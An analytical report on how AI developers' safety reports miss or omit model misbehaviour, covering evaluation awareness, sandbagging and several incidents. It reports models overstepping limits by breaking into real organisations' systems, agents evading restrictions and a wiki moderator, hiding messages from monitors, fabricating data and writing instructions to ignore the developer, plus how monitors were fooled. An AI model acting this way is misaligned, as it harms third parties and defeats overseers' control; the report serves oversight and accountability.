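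Elicitation affects tests of misbehaviour too. In one test of the 5.1 models, Anthropic told the model to complete a harmful side task on a real computer system without alerting a monitor. The company also ran an automated search for instructions that made the model stealthier. With the best instructions, the model succeeded undetected in about 22 percent of attempts when its extended reasoning was switched off. Anthropic says that the search accounts for much of this result, so testers using only the standard instructions would have published a considerably lower rate for the same model. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic says that one model may also look better than another in an audit partly because the testers didn't find the set-up most likely to make it fail.

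Testing may also miss a behaviour because the models doing the testing are too weak. Before training the 5.1 models on computer-use tasks, Anthropic used older, less capable models to check the tasks for exploitable flaws. The new model found exploits that the older ones had missed. A later audit flagged around half of the computer-use environments because they rewarded such exploits or left room for them. Anthropic has since found that weaker models catch more of the flaws when given better prompts and much more computing time, so the earlier check failed at least partly for reasons a developer can fix.

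### Unrealistic settings

A test can also be too unlike real use to bring out the behaviour. Anthropic lists several such weaknesses in its automated audit. Most sessions are in English. Few are very long, although it may take many turns to talk a model into something harmful. When a task involves several AI agents, the investigator model plays all of them except the one being tested. The simulated computers may also contain flaws that let the model tell it is being tested.

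Weaknesses like these are close to the border between untested and unelicited. If a bookkeeping model forged receipts mainly for German clients, and an audit included a handful of German sessions in which no forgery happened to occur, the behaviour would be unelicited. It would be untested if the audit had no German sessions. Readers can tell which applies only if the developer reports how many sessions it ran in each language.

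One remedy, which Anthropic uses sparingly, is to start test sessions from records of real work. A record from an older model contains words and choices that the new model would not have produced, and relying heavily on a few records could limit the audit to a few situations.

### Evaluation awareness

Realism also matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would with a real user. The simplest way to measure this recognition is to have a second model read the transcripts, including the tested model's written reasoning, and look for remarks about being in a test. In the audit of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that such remarks were about as prominent as in earlier models. It reports an average score but not the percentage of sessions that contained such remarks.

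It does give some rates for a related habit during training, in which Mythos 5.1 reasoned about a grader that the prompt had not mentioned. Another Claude model marked each training transcript where this happened. Early in the main phase of training, that was most of the long coding tasks. In tasks related to alignment, the rate was around 5 percent at the end of training. Anthropic considers the awareness in alignment tasks more worrying despite the lower rate, because a model that thinks about alignment graders could undermine the company's oversight.

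Transcripts can't show that a model suspects a test if it never says so. To look for such unspoken awareness, Anthropic uses tools that turn the model's internal activity into short written descriptions. In one audit session, Mythos 5.1 spent many simulated months talking to a user who had become heavily dependent on it. It behaved well, refusing to make the user's major decisions and suggesting a therapist. Nobody in the conversation had mentioned a grader, yet the descriptions included "reward-model scoring example". In its visible reasoning, the model raised the possibility of a test only much later and only briefly.

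The clearest figure is for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 card for that model, reports internal signs of evaluation awareness in about 29 percent of audit transcripts.

The same summary suggests that the model's behaviour in the other 71 percent of transcripts is a more reliable guide, but this is true only if the internal readings catch most of the awareness. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 is more cautious. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company acknowledges that its measures of awareness are imperfect, so it plans to keep other lines of evidence that do not depend on realistic tests, such as monitoring models after deployment.

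A model's awareness of being tested weakens a test only if it changes what the model does. To check whether it does, Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns associated with this awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and repeated the audit. The model then cooperated somewhat more with misuse and with harmful system prompts, while other forms of misbehaviour changed little. Anthropic offers two possible explanations, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real life than the ordinary tests suggest. Or wondering whether a request is a test may be one of the ways the model recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same with real users. thezvi thinks it should not be hard to find out which is right. He also notes that the intervention reduced what the model said about tests but often did little to reduce its unspoken awareness, so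 the experiment may understate the effect of awareness.

Mythos Preview showed much the same pattern. With its awareness suppressed, it still misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without any intervention. This is moderately good evidence that awareness was not the main reason for its good results, at least for the kinds of misbehaviour in the audit.

A model that recognises a test can also behave worse. Among the internal readings from Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found cases where the model apparently thought the environment was fake and took an unauthorised action anyway. Such cases might overstate the danger to real users. A single awareness rate is therefore hard to interpret. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that developers should report the different ways a model frames a test, because they affect its behaviour differently. *Evaluation Awareness Is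 Not One Capability* (2026), which covers eight experiments on 37 openly available models, concludes that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the developer measured.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model that recognises a test might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. According to Kumari's summary of Anthropic's risk report, a model could hold back on a test of dangerous capabilities on a person's instructions or by its own choice. In the second case, it might be trying to make the developer more likely to release it or less likely to monitor it closely.

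To check for sandbagging in the 5.1 models, Anthropic had a grader model read 500 transcripts from chemical and biological tests and 300 from hacking tests. None scored above 1 out of 10. By the 3/*n* rule, 800 clean transcripts put the rate in those tests below about 0.4 percent. Anthropic calls the check "lightweight", which seems fair. The 0.4 percent bound covers only sandbagging that the grader could have recognised, and a wrong answer given on purpose can look exactly like one given from ignorance.

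A model could also escape detection by misbehaving very rarely. If it misbehaved only once in 100,000 conversations, a developer's tests would almost certainly miss it, but it would still misbehave many times after release. Anthropic tested whether its models can act this rarely. It told them to do something harmless 1 percent of the time, such as use a certain variable name in code, and sampled each setting 4,000 times. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have done so about 40 times per setting. When the models had to find their own source of randomness, none of them took the action even once.

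When Anthropic supplied the randomness or a procedure for producing it, Mythos 5.1 did act, though less than 1 percent of the time. The company points out that this is not comforting, since an action that is rarer than intended is even harder to catch. Still, the results are some evidence that current models cannot carry out this strategy unaided, provided the models were trying to follow the instruction. A model that was hiding its abilities might not have been trying.

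### Testing something other than the released model

The test results in a safety report can come from a different version of the model than the one released, as happened with OpenAI's o1 card. When the card came out in December 2024, readers noticed that o1 often scored worse than o1-preview, the version it was replacing. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon explained that the company had run the dangerous-capability tests on an earlier version, which did not follow instructions as well as the one it released. The card had presented the results as o1's. thezvi asked OpenAI which parts of the card applied to the released model but had received no substantive answer two days later.

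If the tests missed a dangerous ability, Roon's explanation leaves two possibilities. The ability may have been untested, because only the final training introduced it, or unelicited, because the earlier version misread the instructions. Either way, the card probably understated what the released model could do, which is more dangerous than overstating it. For the 5.1 models, Anthropic labels the results that don't come from the final versions and states that the rest do.

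The safeguards can differ even when the model is the same. A developer can test a model before adding safeguards, to learn what it can do, or afterwards, to learn whether the safeguards work. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) compared what developers had reported for models of 2024 and early 2025. OpenAI reported both kinds of result for o1. Anthropic reported results only from versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that rarely refuse requests, and did not clearly define those versions. Google's model card for Gemini 1.5 covered only the model with its safeguards in place, as did Alibaba's basic tests of Qwen-2.5. Meta offered one vague sentence about Llama 3.1, and DeepSeek reported no safety tests for R1.

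Bowen and colleagues ran a small study of four models to show why it matters to report both what a model knows and how often it complies with dangerous requests. They first gave each model chemistry questions that indicate dangerous knowledge without setting off its safeguards. They then rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests and counted how often the model complied. GPT-4o and o1 both scored 70 to 75 percent on the chemistry questions, but GPT-4o complied with 50 percent of the requests and o1 with fewer than 15 percent. The two would have looked equally risky if only their knowledge had been reported. Gemini 1.5 Pro also rarely complied but scored only 45 percent on the chemistry questions, so compliance rates alone would have hidden that anyone who got past o1's safeguards would have a more knowledgeable assistant. Bowen and colleagues had no access to the models without safeguards,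 so their knowledge scores are a substitute for a proper test.

Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on the company's own website, where a system prompt contains safety instructions. Good test results from the website would therefore be weak evidence of how the model behaves when a business supplies its own system prompt.

### What a clean result can support

Suppose the developer of the bookkeeping model runs 3,000 long jobs, built from the files of many pilot customers, on the version it is about to release and with the safeguards that customers will get. The model forges no receipts. The developer can then claim that the model probably forges receipts in fewer than 1 in 1,000 jobs like these, provided the model didn't treat the jobs as tests and the grader would have recognised a forged receipt. If customers run a million such jobs a year, the result is still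 compatible with up to 1,000 forgeries a year, so it doesn't support the claim a summary might make that "the model does not forge receipts".

To judge such a claim, a reader needs the following details from the card:

- how many trials the developer ran, how many different scenarios they covered, and where the scenarios came from;
- which version of the model the developer tested, with which system prompt and safeguards;
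- which tools, prompts and computing budget the testers used, and whether further effort was still raising the scores when they stopped;
- how often the model showed awareness of the test, whether the developer looked for unspoken awareness, and how behaviour changed when it suppressed that awareness;
- what the grader counted as a case of the behaviour, and how often it misses one.

Under proposed reporting standards such as STREAM, developers would report some of these details. They can report all of them without publishing the test questions, so keeping the questions secret is not a good reason to leave the details out.

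A clean result is also stronger evidence if the same test has brought out the behaviour in another model, because that shows the test can do so. Anthropic's fictional office meets this condition for blackmail, since Claude Opus 4 nearly always resorted to it there. But Anthropic published the scenario in June 2025, and models trained since then may have been trained on descriptions of it. A newer model that behaves well there may have recognised the scenario. To find out, its developer would need a new scenario, tried first on an older model known to resort to blackmail.

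## Behaviours that occurred in testing but went unnoticed

A developer learns what a test transcript contains only when someone reads it, or when a program flags it and someone believes the flag. Large developers produce far more transcripts than their staff could read, so a company can hold clear evidence of a behaviour for months without knowing it.

### Scores, samples and automated readers

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a tendency to reward hack that the company did not detect until late in training. Most tests end in a score, and a successful reward hack gets the same score as honest work, so the scores alone could not have revealed the tendency.

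A low score can be just as uninformative. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a common test of hacking ability, the model has to find a secret piece of text on another machine. During one exercise in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a real organisation's systems but used up its computing budget before completing the task. A scorer that checks only for the secret text would record this as an ordinary failure.

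Developers can look beyond the scores by reading a sample of transcripts. Until the summer of 2026, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but for most evaluations it only ran automated reviews of a sample afterwards. If six runs out of 141,006 contain a serious incident, a random 1 percent sample has about a 6 percent chance of including at least one of them, and a 10 percent sample has a 47 percent chance.

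Even when the sample includes the relevant transcript, an automated monitor may misjudge it. Anthropic later gave one of its monitors, a Claude model that reviews transcripts after the fact, the record of an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real systems. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed Mythos 5's written reasoning from the record, the monitor flagged about 50 percent.

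### Anthropic's review of its own tests

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two days later Anthropic began checking whether Claude had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company searched 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, looking for signs that it had reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed.

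Anthropic identified three incidents the day after it started looking. In six runs, Claude had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model. Anthropic had told them that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an environment built by Irregular, an outside evaluation company, had left the connection open without either company knowing. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the activity either. Anthropic published its account on 30 July and dated the earliest incidents to April, about three months before.

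Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to search quickly for the relevant runs, and the agent missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic staff found them in August while assembling material for METR. The set contained the January incident with Opus 4.6, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 September.

The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that this scan flagged. It found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. This is much better evidence than the July search, but only about models reaching the internet, because the first scan could have missed a model that forged a receipt on a machine without internet access.

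### What Anthropic had published in the meantime

Anthropic released the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, a month after the first incident, and described its alignment assessment as "comprehensive". *Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* (2026) reports that the 232-page card for Opus 4.7 followed on 16 April. On 24 July, the day it identified the first three incidents, Anthropic published the card for Claude Opus 5. In that card, the company repeated an earlier judgement that Claude Fable 5 (Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards) posed "very low alignment risk".

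Some of these cards are clearer cases of an unnoticed behaviour than others. The January incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6, and further training might have removed the tendency before release, though probably not entirely. The released Opus 4.6 took a severely harmful action in 21 percent of runs when Anthropic later built a simulated exercise resembling the incidents. Anthropic has not given the exact date of the Opus 4.7 runs, so they may have taken place after the card was published, although the company says it regularly runs these evaluations before release.

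Classifying the Mythos 5 incident's omission from the Opus 5 card depends on a matter of hours. If Anthropic staff had already identified the incident when the card was published, it counts as unreported rather than undetected. The distinction matters little here, since the card was about another model and Anthropic told the public six days later.

The behaviour counts as unnoticed rather than untested because Anthropic's hacking tests had recorded it. Those tests had accidentally combined mixed signs of realism with a task that had no solution within the permitted scope. Anthropic says its alignment tests had never included a hacking exercise with those conditions.

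Earlier cards had reported milder forms of the same conduct. In one business test, Fable 5 justified fixing prices after describing the practice as unethical. A careful reader might have expected the model to rationalise breaking a rule, but not to attack real companies.

Only six of 141,006 runs showed the behaviour, probably because few runs reached the internet rather than because the models behaved well once there. In 150 runs of the simulated exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action 82 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1. The simulation was designed to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates don't carry over to ordinary use. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, shows that Anthropic has since made the exercise a standard part of its pre-release testing, and that the card for Mythos 5.2 has a section on the model's willingness to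 publish harmful software packages.

### Reading a transcript and misunderstanding it

By 30 July Anthropic's staff knew what the models had done, but they had partly misunderstood why. They described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had mostly written that the systems they attacked were part of the exercise. They were also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped once it recognised that its target was real.

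Later experiments undermined both points. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output the model had received during its incident, without the context. The copies judged 79 percent of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly stated this in its reasoning for only about 1 percent of its actions. Anthropic also reran the research model from the point where it had stopped. It stopped again only about 5.5 percent of the time, so its good conduct may have been luck.

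The September account therefore attributes the incidents to the open connection and to two kinds of misalignment: the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and they kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic accepts that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed on the basis of what Claude wrote.

A developer can therefore report an event accurately without knowing which behaviour it has seen. Anyone who read only the July account would have learned about the break-ins but formed too favourable a view of the models.

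### OpenAI's search of user conversations

OpenAI has tried to find failures that nobody has yet described by using people's conversations with ChatGPT, which is harder than looking for known ones, as Anthropic did. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) starts from the idea that users often react when a model fails them, even if they don't know what went wrong.

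AI models acting as judges searched past conversations for ones in which the user's mood got worse. They then checked whether misaligned behaviour by ChatGPT might explain the change, and grouped the problems they found into themes. In one case, ChatGPT promised to work in the background and gave delivery times for work it could not do, and the user waited for hours. In another, a user asked for a small program to delete selected data from a spreadsheet, and ChatGPT wrote one that deleted entire rows. The judge could identify this mistake because the user complained afterwards.

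Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's written rules for its models. Without the underlying rates, it is hard to know what share of all violations a search limited to these conversations would cover. For example, if mood worsened in 100,000 of a million conversations, and 2 percent of those contained a violation compared with 1 percent of the rest, the search would cover 2,000 violations and miss 9,000.

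The method also works least well when users are content. In OpenAI's trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, users seemed to like the new version, so their mood would have given little warning. The method may also miss harm to other people. In one case, ChatGPT polished a message that looked like a romance scam, and the judges caught it only because the user had written about their own distress. Sheahan calls this "a fortunate catch". The search covers only users whose settings let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It would not help detect Anthropic's incidents, in which no user was present to become upset.

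The judges can make mistakes too. Using only the conversations, they did detect known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, such as that GPT-5 seemed less warm. This is good evidence that they can detect real differences, but weaker evidence that they would detect a new kind of failure. OpenAI also compared their judgments with human experts' ratings, on a set of conversations in which problems were deliberately made more common than in real use. Because problems are rarer in real use, a larger share of the judges' flags there will be false alarms.

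Conversations of this kind mostly accumulate after launch, so the search can add little to a model's first system card. It could inform a revised card or the tests for the next model.

### Whether "unnoticed" is an excuse

No company could have its staff read every transcript. One person working full-time would need about 12 years to read 141,006 transcripts at ten minutes each, and runs like those in the four incidents, which each lasted between 10 and 34 hours, would probably take longer to read. Automated reading on this scale has only recently become practical. Sheahan found that GPT-5 was a better judge than o3, and o3 better than o1, and suggests that o1, then about a year old, was not capable enough for the job.

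But Anthropic only needed to ask whether any supposedly sealed test had reached the internet, not read everything. Once it asked, it found the first three incidents within a day. It could also have checked the connections before the tests began. Anthropic says that such checks and live monitoring would have helped to surface the problem sooner, and that both it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. However, the question was less obvious before OpenAI's disclosure, and the first search missed an incident even though Anthropic knew what to look for.

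Companies also have an incentive to search less. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that duties to report serious incidents begin only when a company knows about them, and that finding out is expensive. If ignorance were always an excuse, a company that searched less would have less to report and less to answer for. Anthropic could have avoided the bad publicity from its search, at least for a while, by not looking.

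A developer's ignorance of a problem seems excusable if it has looked for the serious problems that are easy to find. By that standard, Anthropic has a weak excuse for not noticing that its models were on the internet. It has a better excuse for not recognising how the models explained away the evidence, because establishing that took weeks of experiments.

### Unread records and dismissed alerts

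A developer can truthfully say that it noticed nothing if its staff never opened the transcript, or if an automated monitor flagged the transcript and staff dismissed the flag. In the second case, however, the developer can't use the excuse that there was too much to read, because the monitor had already picked out what staff needed to look at.

Anthropic has reported that its automated monitors flagged some training environments as faulty, for example because a model could earn rewards by cheating. Human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of these flags as false alarms, so the faulty environments stayed in use longer than they should have. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze changes for about a month, during which it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use.

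A behaviour is unnoticed if the reviewer mistakes a real alert for a false one, but unreported if the reviewer recognises that the alert is real and leaves it in a queue until after the developer publishes its safety report. How bad it is to ignore an alert depends partly on how often the monitor raises false alarms. If it raises a thousand for every real one, an unopened alert is hardly better evidence than an unread transcript.

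Some warnings are small changes in a score. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with some early training exercises meant to teach the model appropriate limits and one without them. Before release, Anthropic saw that the version without the exercises did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Staff found that version more usable, and Anthropic released it. Later experiments led the company to think that removing the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

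Anthropic's account suggests that the records of the four incidents went unread. The company says that neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection before the July review. The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* reports that no automated monitoring had caught these incidents or OpenAI agents' misuse of a public wiki. But the transcripts contained signs of trouble that a simple program could have reported. In the January run, Opus 4.6 tried to abandon the task after losing contact with its target. The command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's test software, and the model tried to give up seven more times.

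A later review could establish whether any such sign reached a person. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate the incidents, examine transcripts from outside the incident period and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. In October it also gave METR the right to publish assessments of incidents without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR's report of 5 November on Anthropic's use of AI in research is separate from this investigation, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes. To determine whether nobody read a record or someone dismissed an alert, METR would need the transcripts and the monitoring system's history, including which alerts it raised, who opened them and what they decided. If someone saw a flag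 on one of these runs in April and understood it, the behaviour did not go unnoticed.

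## Behaviours the developer knew about and left out

Outsiders can rarely show that a developer knew of a behaviour it left out of its safety report. In one 2026 case, however, a public website's records showed that pages written by OpenAI's AI agents had received visits from the company's own network about eleven weeks before the company told the public about them.

### The wiki incident

DseWiki, a German website for programmers that anyone can edit, had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents first managed to post there on 24 May. They were working through timed tasks that involved looking things up on the web, and used the wiki to exchange answers and advice on getting round OpenAI's restrictions. A moderator noticed in June and began deleting the pages, and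 the agents created backups. On 21 June, visitors from addresses on OpenAI's San Francisco network browsed the site as a person would. The agents stopped editing the next day.

Two researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found the pages in late August while searching the web for unauthorised activity by AI agents. Their group, the Nightingale Collective, published a report on 4 September. The same day, Seetharaman and Satter's Reuters article *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* reported that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks. The reporters' sources said the officials kept it quiet while executives dealt with the fallout from the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI said it could not respond to a report it had not been able to review, and confirmed the incident the next day.

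Press accounts differ on the number of posts. Seetharaman and Satter give more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki, while Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) counts 18,000 messages there. SiliconANGLE gives the most useful figures because it separates roughly 17,000 posts on DseWiki from a total of about 18,000 that includes several smaller sites. Ars Technica seems to have assigned the whole total to DseWiki. A letter to OpenAI from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) refers to "nearly 20,000" messages on public websites, which may be the same total rounded up or include posts that researchers found later.

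The accounts also conflict on whether OpenAI noticed. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, nobody did until late August. OODA Loop's *OpenAI agent swarm exposes a blind spot in AI containment* likewise describes the activity as happening without OpenAI's knowledge. Outsiders found the posts in late August, but the visits of 21 June are good evidence that somebody at OpenAI had seen them two months earlier. The visits alone leave a little doubt, since the moderator's deletions might also explain why the editing stopped. But OpenAI has since explained why it did not disclose the incident, which implies that it knew.

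OpenAI's automated monitoring may still have missed the posts. In its August technical report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI says its monitoring of models' written reasoning had mainly covered its own staff's use of coding agents, not research runs. An employee might instead have found the wiki while reading transcripts, or someone outside might have alerted the company. Nolan (2026) notes in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI's statement did not cover what the company had known or when.

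Senior officials may also have found out later than the staff who visited the site. This happened with a similar message board that agents set up in an internal OpenAI file store. On-call staff found it on 27 June while investigating an alert, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not realise it existed. Since knowledge anywhere in the company counts as the company's knowledge, OpenAI has probably known about the wiki posts since 21 June.

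### What OpenAI published before 4 September

OpenAI acknowledged on 5 September that it had not publicly disclosed the wiki incident, so no earlier public document can have described it, though some came closer to doing so than others.

| Date | Document or event | Closest it came to the wiki incident |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June and 9 July | GPT-5.6 system cards | Misalignment that OpenAI later called similar |
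| 6 August | Talk at the Black Hat security conference | Agents leaving notes for each other in an internal file store |
| 26 August | Technical report on the Hugging Face attack | The same notes, and a "hypothetical example" of messages on a shared web page |
| 31 August | Reply to members of Congress | A footnote on unspecified activities in May and June |
| 3 September | Launch of GPT-6 Astra | A new test based on the Hugging Face attack |

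OpenAI's technical report covers events well before the July attack. It describes how agents began leaving notes in the internal file store in May, but its account of May and June leaves out DseWiki. A later passage on unauthorised communication explains how agents had hidden messages in web addresses listed on a shared page. OpenAI illustrates this with an example it calls hypothetical but typical of what it had seen, although by then it had thousands of real examples on the wiki.

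One entry in the report's timeline is misleading. OpenAI dates the "earliest confirmed file written to an external platform" to 26 May, two days after the first wiki post. A reader would naturally conclude that no agent had written to an outside website before 26 May. The entry may still be true, because a wiki post may not count as a file and OpenAI presents the timeline as a list of events before and during the Hugging Face attack.

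OpenAI's reply to Congress is harder to interpret. On 10 August Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, led dozens of members in asking the company how often its models had gained unauthorised internet access from training or test environments. They also asked how often internal models had acted outside their authorised limits in the past year, and how many of these events the company had disclosed to anyone. In a follow-up letter, Casar (2026) complains that OpenAI answered neither question. He quotes a footnote in which the company acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" without describing or counting them.

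The dates fit the wiki, but they fit the internal message board just as well, which OpenAI had already made public, so the footnote can't count as a disclosure of the wiki incident. Casar wrote his letter on 2 September, two days before the wiki incident became public. Anthropic also left such questions open, failing to answer how often its internal models had acted outside their authorised containers, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026).

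The next day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and called it the company's most aligned model. The launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, supports this with a new test of whether a model oversteps its authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 48 percent of cases and Astra in none. However, Apollo Research, quoted in the newsletter Transformer, warned that Astra recognised tests so often that low rates of misbehaviour in Apollo's own tests were not substantial evidence either way. Evidence of what OpenAI's agents do outside alignment tests would have helped readers judge the claim about alignment, even if the wiki agents were not closely related to Astra.

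### OpenAI's reasons for not disclosing it

OpenAI said the wiki incident was not a security incident. The Hugging Face attack had compromised the security of two companies, so OpenAI handled it through a conventional incident response and disclosed the attack the day after linking it to its agents. Anyone could edit DseWiki, and no reporter has described private data being stolen from it. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that the agents' efforts to tamper with the site amounted to attempted hacking, which OpenAI disputes.

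Even if OpenAI is right that the behaviour was not a security incident, it could still have had reason to publish. That classification helps to decide which team handles a problem and which outside parties need an urgent warning, but it has little bearing on whether the public should know how a model behaves. Developers report sycophancy and reward hacking in system cards, though neither is a security incident.

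OpenAI also told Reuters that the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face, so it would not have belonged in a report on that attack. But OpenAI's technical report was not strictly limited to the attack. It describes agents using leaked Hugging Face credentials on 26 May, during a research workload that OpenAI says had no known connection to the July attack. That activity did involve Hugging Face, but the report also includes a passage on unauthorised communication between agents during training, and the wiki activity was clearly relevant to that passage.

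Another of OpenAI's reasons was that the wiki activity resembled misalignment the company had already documented in research on its internal coding agents and in its safety notes for GPT-5.6. This argument was stronger in late August than in June. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months leading up to Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI first described the internal message board at Black Hat on 6 August. On 26 August, OpenAI also reported that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply during one training run. A careful reader of that later report would know that OpenAI's agents sometimes set up their own channels to share information they shouldn't.

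The same reader would not know that they had done so on a stranger's website, thousands of times, and had worked around a moderator's attempts to stop them. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack an "outlier scenario" with an unusual combination of causes, including that some of the hacking exercises were impossible. The wiki agents were doing ordinary research tasks. Their posts suggest that unauthorised coordination did not depend on hacking exercises, so the resemblance to earlier cases made them more important to disclose. According to Casar, METR had listed as an open question whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, and OpenAI had relevant evidence. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that reviewed the attack, could not have found this evidence because, as Redwood Research states, their review did not cover earlier training incidents.

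OpenAI's remaining explanation was that it had historically treated misalignment as a research question, to be communicated in publications such as system cards. This explains why the wiki incident did not go through the process for security breaches, but not why it was missing from a research publication. OpenAI published a preview card for GPT-5.6 five days after the visits to the wiki, and the full card 18 days after. The company might have needed longer to understand what had happened, or the agents might have been running on a model that neither card covered. Reuters and SiliconANGLE do not name the model. If it was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, there would have been no system card in which to report its misalignment.

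OpenAI pointed out that neither it nor the industry had a standard for reporting misalignment that falls short of a security incident. This is a fair excuse for some decisions about borderline cases. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of the Nightingale report, thinks the wiki was not a borderline case and that OpenAI should have reported it immediately, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*.

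Within days, volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes one of them, a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, where agents had made close to 30 edits between May and July. Most of the finds were small, and the volunteers could not link most of them to any company. OpenAI staff had visited DseWiki, but there is no public evidence that they had visited these sites. Even if OpenAI's agents were responsible, the activity could have gone unreported because the company had not noticed it.

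### The six cases of 16 September

On 16 September OpenAI published six reports of misalignment along with new rules for disclosing such cases. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, and Constantin (2026), in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*, describe the cases as follows:

- In October 2025 and January 2026, models uploaded task data and an image to public file-hosting services without asking the user, in order to cite the data or search for the image.
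- An internal model looked for other people's access keys on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and used one while answering questions about company earnings. When it still couldn't find the figures, it made them up.
- Agents working together uploaded a workbook to public hosting services to share it, although their instructions limited them to local files.
- Research models used the internal file store as a message board to pass requests and answers between training runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate.
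- An unreleased model related to Astra added unauthorised instructions to the summaries it wrote of its own earlier work. Some of these told it to ignore messages from the developer. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.
- During its training, GPT-5.6 Sol added instructions to hide mistakes and invent missing data.

Fried and Sabin call all six cases new, but OpenAI had already described the internal message board in August. The wiki incident is not among the six. According to CNA, OpenAI said the reports were an initial set that did not cover all known cases or the full range of severity. OpenAI also warned against using them to estimate how often misalignment occurs, which is sensible because the 27 summaries could be a large or tiny share of those the model wrote.

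The earliest case came to light eleven months after it happened. OpenAI may have discovered it long after the event, perhaps when it searched the records of millions of past training and test runs for misalignment following the Hugging Face attack. An entry in the timeline of its August report seems to imply that no agent had written a file to an outside platform before May 2026. If OpenAI believed this on 26 August, it did not yet know about the October and January uploads, and it noticed them only shortly before disclosing them. But the entry may cover only activity related to Hugging Face, in which case OpenAI could have known about the uploads all along.

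### What OpenAI knew about GPT-5.6 Sol

Of the models in the six cases, only GPT-5.6 Sol had its own system card, so the card can be compared with the later report. Readers of the card already had some warning that Sol tended to be dishonest. In *GPT-5.6*, thezvi concluded from the preview card that Sol was too willing to override users' restrictions and had "a lying problem". He also noted that Micah Carroll, an OpenAI employee, had drawn attention to the model's misalignment in coding tasks.

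The September report describes a more specific behaviour, in which Sol added instructions to conceal mistakes, make up missing historical data and hide mismatches between versions of a source. A user can check a model's answers for lies, but if the model also writes instructions to deceive, and these carry over into later stages of a long task, the user needs to check its notes along the way. OpenAI presented this case as a new disclosure, which suggests that the card did not cover it.

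Because the behaviour arose while OpenAI was training Sol, the company's records almost certainly contained it when the full card came out on 9 July. It is less clear whether anyone had noticed it by then. Fried and Sabin do not report when OpenAI's staff found the case. OpenAI's monitoring of written reasoning had not focused on research runs before the Hugging Face attack, and the company searched its old records on a large scale only afterwards. OpenAI is therefore somewhat more likely to have been unaware of the behaviour in July than to have left it out knowingly. A message from June discussing the instructions would reverse that judgement. Even then, OpenAI would have left out a particular form of dishonesty while reporting that the model was dishonest.

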